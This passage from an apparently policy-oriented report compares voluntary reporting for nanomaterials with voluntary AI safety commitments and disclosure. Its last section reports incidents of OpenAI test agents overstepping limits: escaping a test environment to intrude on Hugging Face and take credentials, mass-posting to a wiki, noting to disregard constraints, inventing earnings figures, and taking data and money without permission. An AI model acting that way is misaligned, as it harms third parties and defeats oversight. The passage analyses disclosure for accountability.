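A complete dossier can still be uninformative. The German Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) reports that, five years after the rules took effect, German authorities often found that dossiers lacked comprehensive data on the identity and properties of nanoforms. The pigment industry disagrees. Two trade associations wrote to the government arguing that the dossiers were complete and that there was no data gap, according to *REACH-Verordnung, Nano* (2026), an entry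 in the German parliament's lobbying register.

Both sides could be partly right, since a dossier can have every field filled in and still not identify the material. But ECHA's decisions support the German view in at least some cases. ECHA gave one registrant of nanoscale silica until April 2024 to define the boundaries of its group of nanoforms (ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check of a set of nanoforms*). It gave a titanium dioxide registrant a similar order, with a deadline in February 2024 (ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check*). Silica and titanium dioxide are two of the most widely used nanomaterials, and four years after the rules began, ECHA still could not tell exactly which powders those two registrations covered.

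### The United States

EPA's 2017 rule drew few reports. EPA had received 90 notifications by May 2025, mostly about metals and metal oxides, according to the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026). Only one arrived in the last year of that period. *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on U.S. Developments* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) gives a total of 89 a year earlier, including two new ones that year.

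EPA received far fewer reports than it expected. When it proposed the rule, it forecast 1,823 reports in the first three years, but it seems to have received about 60. In a 2020 paperwork estimate, *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, it forecast 285 a year for the next three years but received 27 in total. When EPA updated the estimate in 2024, it cut the forecast to nine a year and explained that it had previously relied on expected submissions instead of actual ones.

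By then, 37 companies had reported under the rule, compared with 31 reporters in the voluntary programme, so on a simple count the legal duty added little.

That comparison is somewhat unfair because companies did not have to repeat earlier submissions, so most of the 90 notifications add to what EPA already had. The wider exemption for small companies probably also explains part of the gap between the forecast and the result, although EPA dropped planned exemptions for zinc oxide and nanoclays.

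Another reason may be that companies decide for themselves whether the rule applies. A company that concludes its material has no new properties sends nothing, and EPA cannot review that decision because it has no record of it. A missing report is therefore almost as ambiguous as it was in the voluntary programme.

There is little evidence of what EPA did with the reports. On the federal form for renewing a data collection, agencies are supposed to describe the "actual use" they have made of the information, but in 2024 EPA described how its scientists would use it. In both 2020 and 2024 EPA listed an aggregated report among its tasks, but no such report appears to be public, and it marked the question about publication plans as not applicable. It budgeted 236 staff hours a year for the collection, all for helping companies, processing data and reviewing confidentiality claims, though it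 may count risk assessment under another budget.

EPA's review of new chemicals has achieved more than the reporting rule. Since 2005 the agency has received almost 300 notices about nanomaterials through this review, more than three times as many as under the rule. It has responded with orders that require protective equipment, forbid releases into surface water and restrict uses. EPA says it imposes these limits because it has so little data. A company has to get through the review before it can sell a new chemical, so it has a commercial reason to file, whereas filing under the reporting rule only keeps it in compliance with the law.

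### Which powders count as nanomaterials?

Every count in this section depends on disputed definitions, because a reporting law covers only the materials that meet its definition. France requires a declaration if at least half of a substance's particles, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. The American cut-off is 1 per cent by weight. Large particles weigh far more than small ones, so a substance can meet one test and fail the other.

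Consider two powders made of spheres of equal density. A sphere's weight rises with the cube of its diameter.

| Powder | Small particles by number | Small particles by weight | Passes French size test? | Passes American weight test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 spheres of 50 nm, 40 of 300 nm | 60% | 0.7% | Yes | No |
| 40 spheres of 80 nm, 60 of 200 nm | 40% | 4.1% | No | Yes |

EU laws on chemicals, food and cosmetics also do not all use the same definition of a nanomaterial. In 2022 the European Commission recommended a revised definition for all of them, but the European Parliament did not approve the change for food.

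ANSES sorted the 10,097 declarations by whether they would still be necessary if the French register adopted the 2022 definition. About 90 per cent would clearly stay, and only three would very probably disappear. For 926 the data were too poor to tell, although ANSES thought that 790 of these, which concerned pigments in liquid mixtures, would probably stay. Another 106 might be excluded, depending on how companies read the definition.

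ANSES could not test the vaguest part of the 2022 definition, which covers particles inside a clump only if they are "identifiable". The definition doesn't specify who must be able to identify them or with what instrument. The particles in a clump of silica are hard to distinguish from the clump itself, and ANSES warned that companies could use the wording to stop declaring silica altogether.

A more precise criterion may still let companies avoid reporting. The new definition excludes materials with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, which is the surface area of solid spheres 1,000 nanometres wide. Measurements of surface area can vary by up to 10 per cent even between identically prepared samples. ANSES noted that a company with a material just above the limit might choose test conditions that put it just below. Few companies could do this, since only two declarations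 fell between 6 and 10 square metres per cubic centimetre.

### Missing tests and weak checks

Some companies could not have supplied good data even if they had wanted to, because standard test methods often do not work for nanoforms or have not yet been adapted for them. According to CIRS Group's *ECHA requires companies to provide more data on nanoforms*, ECHA responded with a template on which companies could explain these practical constraints and show that they had made every possible effort. This is fair to the companies, but the explanations do not give regulators any toxicity data.

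Grouping caused similar trouble. REACH lets companies register a set of similar nanoforms together, which saves them from testing each one. The German authorities concluded that the concept was too complex for companies to apply with confidence. In August 2023, more than three years after companies had to start using the concept, ECHA began a two-year project to develop enforceable criteria for grouping.

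The authorities also checked the content of only a few reports. The German review found that ECHA had examined only a few nanoform dossiers in depth, and that many dossiers went out of date because companies had no duty to update them. In 2020, ANSES recommended that France consider a system for verifying declarations.

In France, the feature that probably increased participation most also spread errors. A supplier that declares a substance receives a number, which it can pass to its customers. When a customer enters the number in its own declaration, the register copies in the supplier's data, including any errors. The number makes declaring easier, and customers who receive one learn that they are handling a nanomaterial. In 2025, 92 per cent of declarations used a supplier's number.

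But if the first company in the supply chain leaves out the particle size, every company after it can end up without that information too. Some of these suppliers are foreign companies that use the register only to help French customers and have no duty to complete it. A distributor that uses a supplier's number sees only the chemical name, so it cannot spot mistakes in the other data. Since 2022, French importers have not been able to excuse missing data by saying that a supplier didn't provide them.

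Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding errors. Under French rules, quantities, trade names, customers and nearly all details of a substance's identity except its chemical name are automatically confidential. Companies rarely need to request further confidentiality, and did so in only 127 of the 9,051 declarations in 2025. ANSES has urged the government to reconsider these rules. In the United States, confidentiality claims sometimes prevent EPA from revealing that a chemical it has restricted is a nanomaterial.

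### What did industry object to?

Pigment makers argued that the authorities were counting substances that were not nanomaterials. According to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, the pigment makers' European association, Eurocolour, reviewed 151 pigments and dyes on ECHA's public list and concluded that 50 did not belong there. Some had come from national registers that used different definitions. Eurocolour also said that many pigments were soluble and therefore outside the EU definition.

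The first point is reasonable, because a substance can legally be a nanomaterial in one country and not in another. The second is less convincing, since ECHA defines pigments as insoluble. Misclassification also cannot explain most of the missing registrations. Even if ECHA had wrongly included 100 of the 300 substances it expected, 140 of the remaining 200 would still have been unregistered in November 2020.

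Cost is a more practical complaint, particularly for companies that file often. EPA estimated that one report takes about 106 hours and costs roughly $7,700 in staff time. French organisations filed an average of 8.3 declarations each in 2025, and one filed 133. EPA's estimate doesn't apply to French declarations, which require less information and can reuse suppliers' data, but distributors still depend on their suppliers for information. In 2025 the French government extended the deadline by a month, partly because distributors at the end of the supply chain were receiving their suppliers' declaration numbers late.

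The American rule cost industry little overall. EPA reduced its estimate of the total annual cost from $3.07 million to $69,280, almost entirely because so few companies reported. In 2024 it asked nine companies and trade groups about the burden, and only two replied, neither with substantive comments. This limited response may mean that the cost was tolerable or that the rule affected few of them.

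ANSES has accepted part of the complaint about paperwork. In 2025 it recommended a simpler declaration process for France, but also an end to the exemptions and a wider duty to report. It suggested that companies assign the reporting to the staff responsible for preventing workplace risks, who could use the information themselves.

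## Who reports dangerous AI capabilities voluntarily, and how fully?

The best-known American developers have all joined at least one voluntary scheme, so participation is far higher than in the nanomaterial schemes run by Defra and EPA. But developers usually join an AI scheme by signing a promise, whereas companies joined the nanomaterial schemes by sending a report. Fewer developers have fully reported what their models can do, and the schemes barely cover models that companies use only internally.

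### What have developers promised?

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what they had agreed to. Three of the commitments bear directly on dangerous capabilities. The companies said they would:

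- have staff and outsiders probe their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies;
- publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests.

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so a company that trailed the leaders could sign without having to report anything. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version clearly covered a smaller model that was dangerous in a single field, such as virology.

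At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to write policies on how they would assess risks and at what point they would act to reduce them. Sixteen signed at first, including xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, none of which had made the White House commitments. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* noted that the United States had no binding rules to make companies follow through.

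Neither agreement created a body to collect reports, but two other schemes come closer. One belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when Wang and colleagues studied it. The group's *Progress Update* describes an agreement under which members tell one another in confidence about flaws in their models, attempts to attack them and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks.

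About a year after announcing the agreement, the Forum said that members had shared all three kinds of information. It did not say how many reports they had exchanged or how many each company had contributed. It planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the group and hoped to build other channels that would include governments.

The other scheme is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the Group of Seven (G7) countries backed and the OECD runs. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer its 39 open questions about how they find and manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework is the closest AI equivalent of EPA's Basic part, because it has a set of questions, a public body to receive the answers and no penalty for not responding.

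An American executive order also invited companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By 3 August 2026 the administration had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating these models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 10 September CBS News found that the White House had still not published the framework.

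Some companies had read the AI review framework by then. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these were mostly big companies, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. Any company could read the questions in Defra's nanomaterial reporting scheme, although Defra kept companies' reports secret.

### What changed in late 2026?

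On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) put its length at under 400 words.

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, stop models from hacking into other systems, hire independent auditors, and set up board committees to review the results. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce these promises.

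Under these terms, the accord mainly commits companies to look for dangerous capabilities, not to report them. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). None of the four steps commits a company to tell the government or the public what the auditors find.

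The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Step for each company | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say publicly when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
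| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board | January 2027 |

The auditors have no set date by which they must finish their work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called the deadlines "binding" but did not know of any consequence for missing them, so the deadlines are probably better described as voluntary.

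A declaration signed in Paris on 9 November goes further on disclosure. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers "to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. But the declaration sets no deadline for disclosure after a model is trained or released. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was weak.

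In December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The principles commit developers to building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". They are too general to count as a reporting scheme, and LaCasse wrote that it was unclear whether they were binding.

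### Who joined, and who stayed out?

The table shows which of 11 large developers joined four of these schemes. The Forum column shows membership at the time of Wang and colleagues' study.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | US accord, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
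| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Nine of the 11 developers (82 per cent) joined at least one of the four initiatives. Participation ranged from 36 per cent in Paris to 64 per cent for the White House commitments. By comparison, at most 19 per cent of the companies and associations that EPA approached sent it a report.

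These percentages depend on which developers are counted. Without the three based outside the United States, participation in the September accord rises from 55 to 75 per cent. Adding every company that releases a capable open model would lower it considerably. But no reasonable list of frontier developers would bring participation down to the level of the nanomaterial schemes.

A missing signature is weak evidence about a company's attitude to safety. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the September lunch where the other companies agreed the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*), but neither company signed. Microsoft signed the Paris declaration six weeks later, while Google and Meta signed the accord but not the declaration. Even the official lists can be uncertain. Stanciuc counted ten companies in Paris, including Japan's Sakana AI, but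 the Dutch government's text names nine and omits Sakana AI.

Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's main developers, joined none of the four. They are not eligible for the Hiroshima framework, which accepts only organisations based in places that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions. Zhipu AI's signature in Seoul suggests that Chinese developers will sometimes join when they can.

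The Hiroshima framework has had a response similar in size to EPA's. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 19 published reports in May 2025 and 24 by late November, more than nine months after the launch. EPA had heard from 29 companies and associations after about ten months. Fifty-seven countries belong to a group that supports the G7 process, more than twice the number of organisations that have reported.

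Most of those 24 organisations are not frontier developers. Nine are Japanese and seven are American, and the group includes telephone companies, IT contractors and three firms with fewer than ten employees. The framework is open to companies that use advanced AI as well as those that build it, so, as with EPA's programme, nobody knows how many organisations could have reported.

Nobody outside the government and the companies can calculate the participation rate for the American pre-release framework, because the White House has not said which companies have agreed to share models or which models are powerful enough to qualify. The public cannot tell whether every frontier developer has joined or none has.

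### Have companies kept their promises?

Signing a commitment takes little effort, so what a company does afterwards is a better test. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this for the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reported its models' limitations or shared information with governments. They searched each of the 16 signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024, and counted an indicator as met only if they found enough public evidence that the company had done what it promised.

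The average company scored 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. In the full version of the study, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a slightly lower average of 52 per cent.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. This resembles the American nanomaterial scheme, in which several of the largest contributors already had regulatory staff and completed research. A company that trains frontier models is more likely to have a safety team, a system card and a policy to cite, and journalists and politicians press it harder to produce them.

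Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50 per cent. Some of the 11 do little model development, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the White House should have tailored its commitments to each company's business.

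These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged them to publish anything. A company with excellent security could have scored zero because it did not want to describe its defences to thieves. EPA faced the same ambiguity when a submission contained no toxicity study.

A high score does not show that the promise changed anything either. OpenAI might have published the same documents without making the White House commitments. Kim and Lyon had emissions data on both participants and non-participants, so they could expose the weakness of the American greenhouse gas registry. Nobody has comparable data on AI safety, and the study scored only companies that had signed. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they had done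 to meet it.

They also recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them and allow the public to check the results. The September 2026 accord does better on precision, since anyone can tell whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. It does less well on public checking, because a company could meet all five deadlines without outsiders learning of serious problems its auditor found.

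### How much do capability reports reveal?

The most thorough comparison of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company built its main model, what the model can do, what risks it poses and how people use it.

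The index is itself a small voluntary scheme, because the researchers invited companies to submit their own reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies did so. The researchers compiled reports on the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

Five of the six companies in the index that had made the White House commitments submitted a report, compared with two of the seven that had not. The numbers are small, and signing may not have caused the difference, since a company that likes to appear open may do both. Anthropic was the only signatory that did not submit a report, but it does disclose information in long system cards.

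The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but companies did not necessarily become more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy, added new ones and scored four companies for the first time. If nine established companies had still averaged 58 and the four newcomers had each scored 14, the lowest score in the index, the average would have fallen to about 44 without any company disclosing less. The newcomers could therefore explain much of the drop, but probably not all of it.

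IBM submitted a report on its Granite 3.3 model and scored 95. The researchers had to compile the report on xAI's Grok 3 themselves, and xAI scored 14, the same as Midjourney. A customer or regulator could learn how IBM built and tested its model but would find very little about Grok 3.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the disclosure of dangerous capabilities than it appears, because most of the indicators cover other matters, such as training data and computing power. IBM's models are also not among the most capable, so IBM has less to fear from openness than a company whose model might help somebody build a weapon. The Forum members in the index scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to seek a high one.

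The two studies also share two authors and use similar methods, so they are not fully independent checks on each other. Both mainly record whether a company has disclosed something, so, like EPA's chart of nanomaterial submissions, they show the quantity of disclosure better than its quality.

### Could an outsider check the tests?

A capability report helps readers judge risk only if it describes the tests in enough detail. Suppose a system card says a model completed 5 per cent of hacking tasks, and that the developer considers this safe. If the developer allowed only one attempt at each task, the figure could be misleading, because a real attacker can keep trying. If every attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

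So the same model could look safe or dangerous depending on a detail the developer could report in one sentence. A reader would also need to know whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards, what tools the model could use, and what score would have counted as dangerous. Leaving out such details causes the same problem as leaving out particle sizes did in nanomaterial reports.

Readers of the Hiroshima reports can learn who is responsible for safety at a company, but usually not how close a particular model came to a dangerous threshold. Organisations could answer the questions at any length, and their reports run from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 reports described company-wide practices, ten combined such practices with details of particular models, and only one dealt mainly with individual models.

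The loose format made the framework easier to join, much as EPA's optional form did for its programme, but made the answers hard to compare. Some organisations marked several questions as not applicable. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and a similar share referred back to their own earlier answers. Ranking or scoring the reports would have given companies a stronger reason to write better ones, but University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participants found objections to doing so.

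Voluntary reports can also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until April. A delay of a few weeks matters more for an AI model than for a nanomaterial that stays on the market for years, because millions of people can start using a model on the day it comes out, and its developer may replace it within months.

Some disclosure may also be moving out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, found that developers were increasingly sharing information privately and that progress in public reporting was uneven. Private reports can contain details that would be unsafe to publish. But outside experts cannot correct a report they have not seen, and customers cannot use it to compare companies.

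### What about models that are never released?

Most voluntary reporting starts when a company sells a model or opens it to the public. The White House commitments largely concerned making products safe before release. The transparency index scores one main model for each company, and the American pre-release framework covers models headed to market. A developer could comply fully with these schemes without mentioning a more capable model that only its own staff use.

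Such a model can cause trouble without going on sale. An employee might misuse it, a thief might steal it, or it might act outside the company during testing. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Two of the recent agreements could cover internal models. The September accord commits companies to monitor their models' capabilities, and a company could apply that to internal models, but the results would go to its board. In Paris, developers promised to be able to shut models down "during training and internal use". The promise just before that one, to disclose capabilities, does not mention internal use, so a developer could reasonably read it as covering only released models.

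Coverage of unreleased models is the hardest to measure. EPA could compare the reports it received with a database of nanomaterials that suppliers were advertising. Developers don't advertise unreleased models, so outsiders have no list to compare with the system cards. The largest developers might report on nearly all the models they release, but we don't know what share of all their models they report on.

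### Why is participation higher than in the nanomaterial schemes?

Based on the nanomaterial record, one would have expected few frontier developers to take part. That expectation was wrong for signing voluntary commitments but more accurate for the Hiroshima framework, which requires more work than a signature and offers little reward. Four differences between the two industries help explain the result, but they apply mainly to released models from well-known companies.

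Frontier developers are far fewer than nanomaterial companies, so a government can list them and notice who is missing. A small group can also negotiate. Stan reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the September accord and circulated it before the White House lunch, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. EPA could never have negotiated that way with more than 150 companies. In a group of six, each company can see whether the others have signed, so it cannot simply rely on them to sign.

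But a government can know that OpenAI and Google exist without knowing what models either is training. A list of companies is also less reliable for smaller developers, many of which adapt and release models that others have built. The White House's preview of its testing framework largely left out open-source developers, so the government may know least about the companies it has not invited.

Outsiders can also test a released model themselves. If a developer says that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, researchers can try to disprove this within hours. False claims are therefore riskier than they were for nanomaterial companies, whose powders took months or years to test. Silence is also less useful, because outsiders, unlike the customers in Grossman's argument, may find the capability anyway.

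Outside researchers can look for dangerous capabilities even in models from companies that haven't joined the voluntary schemes, as long as those companies release their models. This can work particularly well when developers let people download the model weights, as DeepSeek does, because researchers can then study the model without the company's permission. But people can also strip out the safeguards, a danger that the Paris signatories acknowledged. And if researchers find a dangerous capability in a downloadable model, the developer can't take back the copies people already have.

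A researcher with an ordinary account can test a closed model only together with its safeguards, so a refusal may hide what the model could do without them. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. The Paris declaration encourages such access only "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the company.

Some dangerous AI capabilities are also selling points, so companies will disclose them even without a reporting scheme. A developer may gain from announcing that its model is extremely good at finding flaws in software, because customers who want to repair those flaws value the same skill. By contrast, a company that makes a powder for sunscreen gains nothing from announcing that it might damage lungs.

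This incentive produces selective reports. It rewards a developer for publishing impressive test results, but not for admitting that its safeguards failed or that it tested too little. It is also weaker for dangerous capabilities that few customers would pay for, such as help with making a nerve agent. A system card could therefore describe accurately and in detail what a model does well and still give a poor idea of the risk.

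A developer with a powerful unreleased model might hint at it to impress investors, or conceal it so that rivals do not learn how far ahead the developer is. Either way, it has little reason to publish detailed tests, because even a developer that wants attention can announce the result without the evidence.

The last difference makes full disclosure harder. Publishing how a nanomaterial harms rats rarely helps anyone hurt people, but a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen might. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason, unrelated to trade secrets, to withhold some results. This is a reason to use private channels such as the Forum's agreement, which lets members share details that would be unsafe to publish.

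Developers can report on dangerous capabilities without publishing hazardous details. For example, a developer can disclose that it tested a model for biological risks, who did the testing, how many attempts they made, and whether the model crossed a threshold. If it publishes none of this, readers cannot tell whether it is being cautious or hiding something.

Companies outside the schemes are in a worse position. When the Forum described its progress, its confidential channel was open only to members, so an outside developer that found a dangerous capability in its model could not use the channel to warn them. It would have to approach a government on its own, publish the details and risk spreading the capability, or say nothing. For a small company with no safety team or government contacts, saying nothing is the easiest choice.

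## Do AI developers report their own incidents?

OpenAI reports some of its incidents, often months late. By November 2026 it had publicly disclosed 27 cases in which, during testing, it lost control of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction), but it had acknowledged more than 80 to investigators in California. Outsiders revealed two of the best-known cases before OpenAI did. Anthropic has also disclosed failures, but much less is public about other developers. They may have had fewer incidents, failed to notice them or chosen not to disclose them.

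### The victim spoke first

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models intrude on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
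| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own models |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| 30 September | OpenAI says it has sent incident notices to 100 third parties |

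Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own. When it publicly disclosed the attack, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Each company had part of the evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its models had left behind, and warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems.

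OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion two days after its 19 July alert, but that alert came six days after the intrusion had ended, so most of the delay was a failure to notice. One of its teams had already seen warning signs in late May, and on 27 June on-call staff investigated an alert but advised that the test did not need to stop. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. It also said that its best monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

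The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the discovery less favourably. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's first announcement said that its security team had found the activity internally. According to the technical report, which partly reconciles these accounts, OpenAI noticed trouble in its own network but needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm the link to the attack.

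OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack (The National, 2026) and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. The quick announcement on 21 July is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if nobody outside the company knew about an incident.

### How complete was OpenAI's account?

OpenAI's first announcement was short. It named one of the models and described the other only as "an even more capable pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026). Many people in the industry wanted more detail. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that John Schulman, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, asked for a detailed transcript. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted AI companies to reveal more about how they use their models internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake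 of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing to build defences.

Hugging Face was also the first to publish a full account. Its report in late July ran to 23 pages, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disclosed in those points that the models had also used accounts on four other services, and that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Most voluntary AI reporting starts when a company releases a model, so a capability report might never have covered this one.

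OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first announcement. The report set out, with dates, what the models did, which warnings staff had missed and what OpenAI planned to change. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research the risks of AI models, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day.

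OpenAI's report contained far better data than most nanomaterial companies sent to EPA. An outside expert could learn what had gone wrong and compare OpenAI's explanation with somebody else's. OpenAI still withheld the name of one affected company, calling it "Organization 1", which was probably reasonable if that company had not agreed to be named. But few incidents attract as much attention as this attack, which was already in the news when OpenAI wrote the report, with rivals, researchers and the victim all asking for details.

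### What about less famous incidents?

Outsiders were also first to reveal the next major case. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

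The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. If so, OpenAI knew about the wiki and did not tell the public, whereas it was slow to report the Hugging Face attack because it did not know its models were responsible. Better monitoring would help only with the second problem.

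OpenAI published the framework in mid-September with reports on six incidents. It said its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had lacked a systematic way to report such findings. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep incidents to itself. Forlini thought none of the six seemed as serious as the Hugging Face attack. In one, a model in training left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model invented earnings figures for a California county.

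Some of the later reports were more serious. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by 16 October. OpenAI rated two of the four newest as "critical". In one of those, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the website.

All four of these incidents happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. On 26 June, for example, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI didn't discover this until September.

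OpenAI had also sent private notices to 100 third parties by 30 September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It sent them when a model had bypassed an organisation's security controls, might have made an online service less available or had otherwise harmed a website or service. Recipients can then check their systems for damage, but the public, other developers and regulators do not learn what happened unless somebody publishes the notices.

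### How many incidents did OpenAI leave out?

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the best available estimate of coverage. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, which puts coverage at 34 per cent at most.

That is close to the 31 per cent of commercial nanoscale chemicals that companies reported to EPA, but the two figures measure different things. EPA had to estimate the size of the market from product databases. California got its total from OpenAI, so it includes only the incidents the company knew about. In September, OpenAI was still discovering incidents from June, so the true total is probably higher and the coverage lower.

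The figure also depends on what counts as an incident. Some cases on OpenAI's disclosure page, such as the invented earnings figures, involve bad behaviour that might not qualify as a loss of control. A single loss of control might also involve many attempts by many agents. OpenAI told California about "over 80" cases and notified 100 third parties, but outsiders can't tell from these numbers how many organisations a typical incident affected.

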